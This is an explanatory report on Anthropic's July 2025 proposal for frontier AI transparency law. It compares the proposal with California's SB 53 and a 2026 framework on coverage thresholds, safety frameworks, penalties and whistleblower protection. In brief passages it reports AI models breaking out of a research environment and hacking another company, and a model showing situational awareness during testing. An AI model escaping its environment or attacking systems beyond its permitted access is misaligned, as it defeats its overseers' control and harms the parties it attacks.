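# Anthropic's July 2025 transparency proposal for frontier AI developers

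## What Anthropic proposed in July 2025, and why then

On 7 July 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, proposed a law that would make the largest AI developers publish how they assess and reduce the most serious risks from their models. The proposal consists of a short post, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), and a two-page outline headed *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, neither of which is a bill. Anthropic offered the proposal for use at federal, state or international level and left much of it open, including how large a company must be for the duties to apply.

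The outline would require a covered developer to write and follow a Secure Development Framework (SDF), a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. These are threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and significant harm from a model that acts autonomously against the intent of its developers and users. The developer would post the plan on its website, publicly certify that it was following it, and publish a system card with each new model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, and the attorney general could seek civil penalties, though companies would have 30 days to correct a violation. The outline does not assign an outside body to check the plan or the tests, or let any official block a model's release.

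### The documents, and the law as it stood

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, summarising how it tested the model, what it found and what safeguards it added. System cards can include unfavourable findings. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and then its head of policy, noted in *Import AI 431* (2025) that the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a jump in signs of "situational awareness", meaning that the model sometimes behaved as though it knew it was an AI tool.

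Anthropic modeled the SDF on the voluntary safety policies that several companies already had. It released its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The version in force from October 2024, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic defines certain dangerous capabilities in advance, tests each model for them, and applies stricter security and safety measures once a model crosses a threshold. In the July post, Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar policies.

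No US law then required what Anthropic was proposing. In March 2025 Anthropic pointed out that frontier companies did not have to have a safety policy, "even one entirely of their choice", let alone publish it or document their tests. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes the requirements of California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, as the nation's first on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. So in July 2025 a developer could have withdrawn its safety policy without breaching any disclosure rule.

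### The freeze on state AI laws

Six days before Anthropic published its proposal, the Senate rejected a measure that would have discouraged every state from adopting such a rule for ten years. The House had already passed a version of the freeze in President Trump's tax and spending bill, as Quartz reported in early June. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the House version, which covered state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI.

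Under the Senate's version, a state that kept enforcing its AI laws would have risked losing federal broadband funding. The amount at risk was disputed. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* gives $500 million of new money for the text that the Commerce Committee released on 5 June. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said a later draft held $42 billion hostage, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

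Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attacked the freeze in a New York Times essay on 5 June, the day the Senate text came out. The essay is in effect a first draft of the July proposal. Amodei granted that a patchwork of inconsistent state laws could be a burden, but called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that might change the world within two years. He argued that without a federal plan, the country would have neither state action nor national policy. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reports that he wanted a national standard requiring developers to adopt policies for testing their models, publish those policies along with their plans for reducing risk, and disclose what they did after seeing the test results. In the meantime, states could pass narrow transparency laws that a federal standard could later supersede.

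Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* objected that an established firm was asking for rules that would reduce its competition. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic already published most of what it wanted the law to require and would have had little new to do. But the July outline exempts start-ups and very small companies, so the rivals it would burden are mostly other large developers.

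Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) lists the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks among the freeze's supporters and describes it as a top priority for Microsoft and Meta. By the Commerce Committee's count, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed it. Axios (2025) reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a weaker version with the freeze's sponsor, Ted Cruz, then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the freeze altogether. The floor log of the U.S. Senate (2025) records a 99 to 1 vote to strike it at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against.

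Anthropic mentioned neither the freeze nor the vote in its July documents, so the proposal's link to them is inferred from the dates and from Amodei's essay, though the inference is fairly safe. Had the freeze passed, a state that enacted the outline would have risked losing its broadband money. After the freeze failed, the outline became useful as a text that state legislatures could adopt, and Congress still had no federal standard to offer. Amodei later drew the connection loosely. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (October 2025), he recalled opposing the freeze because it offered no federal alternative and added that he had proposed a uniform standard "months ago", which could mean the essay or the July proposal.

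The Trump administration was another reason for Anthropic to propose a disclosure law, which was about the lightest regulation available. The administration was about to publish an AI action plan and, as Axios observed on the day Anthropic released its proposal, was focused on competition and had no interest in strict rules.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Anthropic had been asking for mandatory disclosure since at least 31 October 2024, when it published *The case for targeted regulation*. That request was larger than the July 2025 proposal. Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months and described its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a prototype for regulation. It wanted companies to publish RSP-like policies and risk evaluations for each new generation of models, with "some mechanism to verify the accuracy of these statements". It preferred federal law, with state law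 as a backstop if Congress proved too slow.

Eight months before its proposal, Anthropic had also identified the proposal's weak point. It wrote that a company under a pure disclosure law could simply declare very weak safety practices. It argued that the law should therefore also push companies towards policies that work, for example by having regulators name the threats a policy must address, or by setting the standards it must meet.

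The July 2025 outline keeps only part of that. It lists the threats an SDF must cover but omits cyberattacks, which the October post had treated as a leading danger alongside biological and chemical weapons. It sets no standard for how good the safeguards must be. Anthropic had previously wanted a way to verify companies' statements, but it now proposed that companies certify their own compliance and face penalties for lying.

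The March 2025 statement falls between the two. In it, Anthropic responded to a draft report from a working group on frontier AI that California's governor had set up, and welcomed the group's emphasis on transparency. Anthropic wrote that governments could require disclosure in a "light-touch way that does not impede innovation". The statement did not repeat the earlier demand for stronger incentives. That omission proves little by itself, because the statement was a short reply to someone else's report, but the July documents also leave the demand out.

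### Anthropic's reasons for an interim step

Anthropic argued for disclosure because there was nothing better yet to write into law. Industry, governments and academics were still working out how to evaluate models and what safety standards to agree on, which Anthropic expected to take "months to years". A disclosure rule could start sooner because it requires companies to describe their methods, which they can do before anyone agrees on which methods are right. Anthropic called for periodic review of the size thresholds and for standards that could adapt as a consensus formed, but it named no date or event at which firmer rules should replace this interim step.

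Anthropic also argued that rigid rules would not last, because evaluation methods become outdated within months. Test results from the period support this. In the October 2024 post, Anthropic cited SWE-bench, a set of real-world coding problems, on which the best models went from solving 1.96% to 49% in a year. Scores rose even faster on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, where the best result went from 2% at its launch in November 2024 to 25% by December, as Clark recounted in *Import AI 420* (2025). A statute that fixed a particular test and pass mark would soon have been obsolete.

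The speed of change is a reason not to put tests in a statute, but it doesn't support everything Anthropic concluded from it. An agency can replace its tests as they become outdated. A general duty to take reasonable precautions would hardly become outdated, and Anthropic itself had suggested a reasonableness standard in October 2024. The speed of change also doesn't explain why no outsider should check whether a company is following its own plan.

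The remaining reason was that publishing was voluntary, so without a law developers could stop as their models became more powerful, when the information would matter most. Clark told Congress in June 2025 that every US frontier lab had published a policy on testing its models and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had not. (Anthropic had written in March that "not all companies" had or published such policies, which is consistent with Clark's claim only if it meant a wider group.) If Clark was right, the law would have changed little for US labs at first, and its main effect on them may have been to keep them publishing. A developer could still have weakened its framework, provided that it published the weaker version and followed it.

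Anthropic also argued that published frameworks and system cards could give policymakers evidence on whether further regulation was warranted, at a time when people disagreed about whether and when AI models could pose catastrophic risks. Amodei had made the same point in his June essay. The quality of that evidence would depend on the companies, which under the outline would choose and run the tests, summarise the results and redact trade secrets, with a brief justification for each redaction. Lawmakers would still have a good deal more information than they could count on in 2025, and they could at least compare companies' practices.

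In June 2026, Amodei gave a similar reason for the choice in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that legislation drafted before anyone knew what the risks would look like might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He also wrote, more frankly, that measures such as transparency laws were "not enough" and "have felt like all that was possible". The July 2025 post presents the proposal's lightness as a merit, but by this later account it was partly a concession to what politicians would accept. By then Amodei was arguing for binding rules that went beyond transparency.

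### Jack Clark's part

Neither the post nor the outline names an author. Clark headed the policy work at Anthropic, so he probably contributed to them. Amodei had argued for a transparency standard under his own name before July.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, testified before the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025, twelve days before the company published its proposal. He did not ask for a transparency requirement. The written *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) makes three requests: tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, more federal capacity to test AI models, and faster adoption of AI by government agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would do the testing. Transparency came up mainly in a contrast with DeepSeek, whose models, Clark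 said, showed the same risks as American ones without the safeguards. He used that contrast to argue for government testing. The hearing was about competition with China, which probably explains the choice of subjects.

The July post entered the committee's record through Clark's written answers of 10 September 2025. Representative Seth Moulton had asked which international norms on the military use of AI should be non-negotiable. In *Questions for the Record* (2025), Clark replied, among other things, that the United States could lead by "encouraging" frontier developers to include guardrails in their models, and he referred the committee to the post for details. That describes the post loosely, because the post is about compulsory disclosure. When Moulton asked what the committee itself could do, Clark returned to export controls, government adoption and putting the testing centre on a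 permanent footing, and did not suggest enacting the post's outline.

Clark's newsletter gives a better idea of what he thought. On 14 July, a week after the proposal, he discussed *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) which argues that rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Writing expressly as "Jack who is at Anthropic", Clark said he spent his days on the problem that a tiny set of private companies was building extremely powerful technology and existing regulation did not give the public enough information about it. He did not mention Anthropic's proposal, though it too would regulate companies according to their size.

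By the autumn Clark was asking for more than the July outline contained. In September, as California's legislature considered SB 53, he wrote that Anthropic would prefer a federal standard but that the bill was a solid blueprint without one, AI News reported. At a conference in Berkeley the next month, he told the audience to make AI companies disclose whatever the public was anxious about. On misaligned AI systems he said "Force us to publish details on this", which is close to the July proposal. But he also wanted the public to force companies to share economic data, and to monitor their platforms for harm to mental health and to children and share what they found. He said that some crisis was sure to come and that a transparency regime should be in place before then.

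## Which developers are covered and what they must publish

Anthropic meant its proposal to apply only to the largest developers of frontier models, but it did not settle on a threshold. In the post, Anthropic lists five possible measures: the computing power used to train a model, the cost of that computing, the model's performance on evaluations, and the company's annual revenue and research spending. The outline gives no figures, and the post gives them only for company size, citing about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending as examples from Anthropic's internal discussions.

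Anthropic also doesn't specify how the measures combine. In the outline, it defines frontier models by "a combination of thresholds", which could mean all five or only some of them. It then exempts start-ups and very small companies based on "either an annual revenue or aggregate R ...". This could mean that the law covers only companies that pass both thresholds, that it covers any company that passes at least one, or that legislators should choose just one measure. The "or" in the post could be read in the same ways.

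### Three firms under three rules

The three invented firms below show how much depends on this. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a firm's largest model. In this example, Firm C spends less than $1 billion a year on research, and no firm's capital spending comes near that figure.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $150 million | None | $600 million |
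| Annual research spending | $200 million | $1.2 billion | Under $1 billion |
| Training compute | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| July 2025 figures, one is enough | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| July 2025 figures, both needed | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| Advanced AI Framework | Not covered | Covered | Covered if its revenue comes from AI |

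So the same 2025 figures cover all three firms or none, depending on how one reads "or". Even the reading that covers all three assumes that their models count as frontier models. Anthropic gave no compute threshold, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would exclude Firm C.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

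Firms A and B are therefore frontier developers, but not large ones. They would publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They could not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they would have some duties concerning incidents and employees. But the clause on civil penalties names only large developers. Firm B could spend $1.2 billion a year building frontier models without publishing any plan for keeping them safe, unless a parent company's revenue made it a large developer. The law does not cover Firm C, which has enough revenue but trained its largest model with less than a third of the required compute.

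Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal from June 2026, lowers the compute threshold to 10²⁵ and accepts research spending as an alternative to revenue. A covered developer must exceed that threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This removes the ambiguity in the 2025 proposal. It brings in Firm B because of its spending, and Firm C if its revenue comes from AI rather than, for instance, retail. Firm A drops out, although it used as much training compute as Firm B.

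### Company size or model

Thresholds based on company size have a practical advantage because revenue and spending appear in a company's accounts. A developer can tell before it trains a model whether the law will apply, and outsiders can check. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists both among the considerations the department must weigh when it reviews SB 53's definitions. Size thresholds also spare small firms the fixed costs of compliance, which take a larger share of a small budget.

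The case for regulating by model is that the danger comes from the model, whoever owns it. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that further legislation may then be necessary. Because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, legislators use training compute as a substitute, but a fixed compute threshold can cover too many models or too few. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that as computing advances and investment continues, more models could exceed the threshold and bring in more developers. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it worried that some powerful models might fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Both could happen at once if computing gets cheaper while better training methods get more out of each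 operation.

SB 53 uses both kinds of threshold. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025), the combination is meant to reach the largest developers and the riskiest models without burdening smaller companies. However, a developer that falls short on either measure, as Firms B and C do, avoids the full duties. The Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the Legislature would have to enact them.

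Anthropic's 2026 framework goes a little further than periodic review. It suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. But such a threshold would cover Firm A only if it also replaced the revenue and spending thresholds.

### The regulatory capture dispute

Whoever sets the thresholds decides which competitors bear the cost, which is why critics accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to serve its own interests. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* recounts that Jack Clark described AI as a "real and mysterious creature" in an October 2025 post on X. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied on 14 October, calling Anthropic's conduct "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blaming the company for a "state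 regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). By then Anthropic had opposed the freeze on state AI laws, which the White House supported, and had endorsed SB 53. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) treats the dispute as being about state regulation as much as federal policy.

Dario Amodei replied a week later that SB 53 exempted any company with less than $500 million in revenue, that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption, and that Anthropic had tens of thousands of start-ups as customers. He overstated the exemption, since smaller frontier developers still have the lighter duties. But the law's revenue threshold is five times the $100 million that Anthropic gave as an example in July, so the law is easier on young companies in this respect.

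In the summer of 2026, WIRED asked Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of US state and local government relations, about the threshold. Fernandez said it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". The interviewer, Maxwell Zeff, was less sure. He wrote that Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral had raised billions of dollars and might reach it soon, although their revenue was still far below Anthropic's. Zeff thought Anthropic would do better to argue that any company able to build a powerful model should face the same rules, because the risks are the same.

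Start-ups of this kind resemble Firm B. SB 53 gives them light duties until their revenue grows, while Anthropic's 2026 framework could give them the full set as soon as they spend $1 billion a year on research, perhaps before they sell anything. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore stronger against the 2026 framework than against SB 53, though a company that spends that much on research can afford to write a safety plan.

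Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Sacks objected that a regulatory agency would create long queues of models waiting for approval. Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. He granted that large firms find compliance easier, but pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The objection about queues doesn't apply to the July 2025 proposal, which would not have required models to be approved.

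Some advocates of stricter rules suspect Anthropic of the reverse. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic was weaker than a rival bill in Congress, and read as though business interests had prevailed over safety concerns. In December, Amodei responded to criticism of the company's record. In the Chinese translation published in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), he accepts that regulatory capture happens in some industries but says the way critics apply the idea to AI makes little sense. He adds that Anthropic had earlier drafted a stronger text that contributed to SB 53, and that the bill's author weakened it so that at least one other large developer would not oppose the bill.

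### The Secure Development Framework

The outline sets seven minimum requirements for an SDF, which a company must have in place before it deploys a model:

1. Identify the models to which the SDF applies.
2. Describe how the company plans to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including its standards, its tests of dangerous capabilities and its safeguards.
3. Set out the process for changing the SDF.
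4. Name the corporate officer with primary responsibility for carrying it out.
5. Describe how employees can raise concerns about it, and how the company protects them from retaliation.
6. Require the company to confirm separately, before it deploys a frontier model, that it has put the SDF into practice.
7. Keep copies of the SDF and its updates for at least five years.

Only the second item directly addresses what a company does about a dangerous model, and Anthropic did not specify how detailed it must be. The others are mostly administrative, though a named officer gives a regulator someone to question.

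An SDF must cover weapons threats and significant harm from models acting autonomously, but Anthropic did not quantify "significant". SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's list omits cyberattacks, so an SDF would not have to cover a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's computers, though it might have to cover a model that did so autonomously. Anthropic closed this gap in its 2026 framework, which lists offensive cyber operations as one of four risks.

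The proposal doesn't require outside audits or safety incident reports. A company's secure development framework (SDF) must explain how it deals with "unreasonable" risk, but Anthropic did not define the word. A developer that considered a 1% chance of its model helping someone build a biological weapon reasonable could say so in its SDF, release the model and comply fully.

### System cards, certification and redaction

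A company would have to publish a system card when it deploys a new model or adds "a substantial and new capability" to an existing one. In the post, a company would instead update the card when it substantially revises the model. The difference could matter when a company makes a model much better at something it could already do, such as biology, which is a substantial revision but arguably not a new capability. Under either text, a company that used a model only internally would not have to publish a card.

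The company would publicly certify its compliance and describe the safeguards it had put in place. The outline doesn't specify how often the company must certify. In its 2026 framework, Anthropic made the certification annual and addressed it to a government agency.

The two July documents also differ on redaction. For system cards, the post allows a company to withhold information that could compromise public safety or the safety and security of the model. The outline adds trade secrets and "confidential business information", which could cover a great deal. Each redaction must come with a brief justification, but no one is assigned to check it. SB 53 doesn't list confidential business information as a reason to redact, and it requires developers to keep the unredacted information for five years.

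Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) grades developers on how much they disclose, and its *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows what a brief justification can look like. Anthropic earned 3 out of 18 points on the opening indicators, which all concern training data, and on 11 of the 18 it explained that the information was proprietary. The scores show that a company known for publishing long system cards can still withhold a lot, and that a one-line reason is easy to supply. They aren't evidence that Anthropic's safety testing was poor or badly reported, and the July proposal would not have required any of this information. The graders also marked down a passage in the Claude 4 system card that named two data filtering methods after the word "including", because readers could not tell whether the list was complete.

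### A standard that the company writes for itself

Companies' freedom to weaken their own SDFs matters most when a new model would break the existing rules. Suppose a developer's SDF rules out releasing any model that passes a certain test of biological knowledge, and its next model passes. The developer could raise the threshold through its own amendment process, post the new SDF, release the model and truthfully certify that it had complied.

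Anthropic's best reply is that the public would at least see the change and could criticise it. That has some value, as criticism of Anthropic's own policy shows. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the charge that Anthropic quietly weakened its RSP by dropping commitments, including ones to plan for pauses and to define the next safety level before training models at the current level. Whether or not the charge is fair, critics could make it in such detail only because the policy was public.

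The outline makes it hard for outsiders to track changes to a company's secure development framework (SDF). Companies must publish the SDF "under which they are currently developing" their models. They must keep old versions, but they don't have to post them, announce a change or give a reason, so critics would have to save and compare the versions themselves. California's SB 53 fixes much of this by requiring large developers to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer could still change its framework and release a model before the public saw the new text.

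A framework that a company wrote for itself can still affect what the company does. Kahn reports that OpenAI introduced tighter controls in August 2026, partly because its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own framework. OpenAI was also responding to an incident in July, when its models broke out of a research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. It is hard to know how much the framework contributed and how much the embarrassment did. An SDF that met only the outline's minimum would also not have covered cybersecurity, the risk category that mattered in this case.

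Some companies' documents are more informative than others. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature credited major developers with making it an industry practice to publish frameworks, but found that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. Anthropic's July outline had asked only for a summary, but when the company endorsed SB 53, it also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards than the bill required.

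By June 2026 Anthropic had a stricter test of whether a document was informative. Under its Advanced AI Framework, developers would publish a risk report every six months, and a reader of the public version should be able to reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to that of someone with all the company's information. Anthropic wrote that "self-assessment is not enough," so an independent evaluator would then review the report, including its redactions.

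## How false statements are punished and whistleblowers protected

Under the July 2025 proposal, nobody outside a company checks its SDF, so the duties depend on a penalty for lying and on employees willing to report a lie. The outline's three lines on enforcement would prohibit "intentionally false or materially misleading statements related to SDF compliance", let the attorney general seek civil penalties for material violations, and give companies 30 days to correct a violation before any penalty.

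The outline doesn't give the size of the penalty. It also doesn't specify which attorney general would act, perhaps because Anthropic wanted the text to work at both the federal and state level. It assigns no one to investigate, so an official who suspected that a company had skipped a test would have to use the office's existing powers to demand the internal records needed to prove it.

It is also unclear whether "intentionally" applies to materially misleading statements as well as false ones. Suppose an executive certifies, without checking, that the company ran every test in its SDF, when it had missed one. The statement is not intentionally false, but it might still count as materially misleading if that doesn't require intent. In the post, Anthropic wrote that the ban would keep enforcement focused on "purposeful misconduct", which suggests that the executive would not be punished.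 SB 53 is stricter. It exempts a false statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, and certifying the tests without checking is hardly reasonable.

### Why the lie has to be illegal

Anthropic presented the ban on false statements mainly as a way to protect whistleblowers. Many whistleblower laws protect employees only when they report a breach of the law. A company's safety policy is not law, so an employee who reports that the company ignored it may have no protection. Once a statute forbids the company to lie about following its policy, an employee can report such a lie as a breach of the law, and the existing protections apply.

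California's main whistleblower statute is Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* (2026). It applies when an employee has "reasonable cause to believe" that information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation, even if the employee turns out to be wrong. The employee can report to a government agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem, but the statute does not list journalists or outside experts.

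California's working group on frontier AI had described the same gap as Anthropic in a June 2025 report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, quotes the group's example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol, which may be dangerous without being illegal. But the working group suggested considering broader protection than Anthropic proposed, covering good-faith reports of risk whether or not anyone had broken a law.

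Anthropic's remedy also depends on where the employee works. Federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers only in particular industries or for reporting particular kinds of misconduct. The whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers fraud and securities violations, so it would help only if a lie about safety also deceived investors. Business groups opposing parts of SB 53 nevertheless told the committee that the Act protects employees who report safety violations. If Congress had enacted the outline, an engineer in California could have relied on section 1102.5, which covers breaches of federal statutes, while an engineer in a state with a weaker law might have had no protection.

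In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to fill the federal gap. The bill would protect employees who report certain dangers to public safety or breaches of federal law. It was still pending when Anthropic published its proposal, and neither July document mentions it.

### Two engineers

Suppose a company promises in its SDF to test whether each new model could help someone build a biological weapon. The company releases a model and certifies that it ran the test. An engineer looks for the results and finds that nobody ran the test.

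Under the outline, the certification would be illegal if the company knew it was false, and possibly even if it didn't. The engineer may not know what the executives knew, but section 1102.5 requires only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. Knowing that the company certified a test it never ran should be enough. The engineer could tell a manager or the attorney general, and the company could not lawfully retaliate.

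Now suppose the company ran every test and certified this truthfully, but an engineer then discovers that the model can guide an amateur through an attack on a hospital's computers. The SDF doesn't mention cyberattacks, and the outline doesn't require it to. Nobody has lied, so the engineer has no breach of the outline to report. Some other law might help. A staff notice at CSUDH, a California state university, lists unsafe working conditions among the things employees may report, but that protection concerns the safety of employees, not patients.

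The outline gives this engineer some protection, because an SDF's whistleblower process must cover concerns about the SDF's content as well as breaches of it. If the company promised not to retaliate and then fired the engineer, it would have broken its SDF, and its next certification might be a lie. But the outline gives the engineer no right to sue or to get the job back.

A company's internal process can also cover less than the outline's wording does. In December 2025 Anthropic published its policy for reporting breaches of its RSP. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), people can report anonymously, and reports go to the officer responsible for the RSP, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. The policy covers suspected noncompliance with the RSP, so it may not cover a danger that the RSP omits. AIWI, which campaigns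 for AI companies to publish such policies, could not tell which law supported Anthropic's statement that these internal reports are legally protected.

The legal basis matters because employees do face retaliation for reporting internally. AIWI cites Securities and Exchange Commission figures in which 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported inside the company. That doesn't show that reporting externally is much safer, since most insiders report internally first anyway (75% in the commission's successful cases in 2021).

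SB 53 partly protects the second engineer. It covers an employee who reasonably believes that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But its definition of catastrophic risk counts a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and an amateur directing the model might count as oversight. The harm would also have to meet the law's high threshold for casualties or property damage.

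The business groups objected that "specific and substantial danger" is subjective and that a rule tied to illegal acts is clearer. Their objection is reasonable, because researchers often disagree about what is dangerous, and a company needs to know which reports it must not punish. But a rule tied to illegal acts leaves out reports of dangers that legislators failed to foresee, which are the reports legislators most need about a new technology.

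### Breaking the plan, and curing the lie

The outline requires companies to "develop and follow" an SDF, but it bans only false or misleading statements. It would let the attorney general seek penalties for "material violations" but doesn't specify whether these are violations of the ban alone or of any duty. If they are violations of the ban alone, a company that broke its SDF and said nothing about it would face no penalty.

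Certification closes most of this gap. A company that breaks its SDF must either certify falsely, which is illegal, or fail to certify, which anyone can see. But because the outline doesn't say how often companies must certify, a company could certify honestly in January, drop a safeguard in March and say nothing more until it released its next model. It is uncertain whether anyone could fine the company for this, but an engineer who noticed would probably still have protection in California, because section 1102.5 covers violations of a statute whether or not they are punishable.

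The 30-day right to cure is harder to defend. A company could falsely certify on 1 March that it ran a biological-weapons test on a model, and release the model the same day. If the attorney general notified the company on 1 June, it could post a correction by 1 July admitting that it never ran the test. By then, people would have been using an untested model for four months. Anthropic did not say whether the company would also have to run the test or withdraw the model, or whether the 30 days start with the violation or with a notice. If a correction is enough, a company could lie until someone caught it and then avoid any penalty by correcting the statement.

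A cure period makes more sense for honest mistakes, such as a broken link or a missing page. The business groups made this argument when they asked for at least 60 days in SB 53, complaining that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error. A public admission would also damage a company's reputation and put the truth on record, which is the purpose of a disclosure law. But neither argument requires a cure period for deliberate lies, which legislators could have excluded. The California Legislature left out the right to cure altogether.

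### Stronger rules in SB 53 and the 2026 framework

SB 53 and Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework fill many of the gaps in the outline, though not the same ones.

| | July 2025 outline | SB 53 | Advanced AI Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | About SDF compliance | About compliance, and about catastrophic risk and its management | About compliance, required evaluations and required disclosures |
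| Breaking one's own plan without lying | Penalty unclear | Penalty | Not among the listed penalties |
| Size of penalty | No figure | Up to $1 million per violation | Grows with global revenue and repeated violations |
| Right to cure | 30 days | None | None mentioned |
| Anonymous internal channel | Not required | Required of large developers | Required, for contractors too |
| Ban on retaliation | Relies on existing law | Yes, for certain employees | Yes, for good-faith reports |
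| Ban on contracts that stop reports | No | Yes, for certain employees | Yes |

Anthropic's July documents contain no rule against punishing employees who raise concerns about violations, but Anthropic included one when it summarised the proposal in late 2025.

SB 53 caps the fine for one violation at $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for the law's full duties, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. According to the Assembly committee, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. The vetoed bill that preceded SB 53 would have set some penalties at up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. In its 2026 framework, Anthropic proposed penalties that rise with revenue but gave no rate. At an arbitrary rate of 1%, a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay $100 million, which it would find harder to treat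 as a business expense.

The whistleblower rules in SB 53 are stronger than its fines. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses the anonymous channel. In *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the secure channel and the duty to inform employees of their rights.

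The main weakness of these protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, though others can still use section 1102.5. The same late amendments removed contractors, including outside testers and auditors. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the changes also weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Anthropic's 2026 framework would cover contractors again.

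### Complaints and lawsuits in 2026

The clearest public accusation under SB 53 is that a company failed to follow its own framework. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, found no such tiers for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had published evaluations under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and described the new document as an explanation of how its practices match legal requirements.

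On the reported facts, the accusation is serious, because the promise was specific and anyone can look for the tiers. According to the Midas Project, the older policy doesn't assess loss of control, so it is a poor substitute in that category. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. The episode also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, since a company that promised only to "consider" loss of control would be much harder to accuse.

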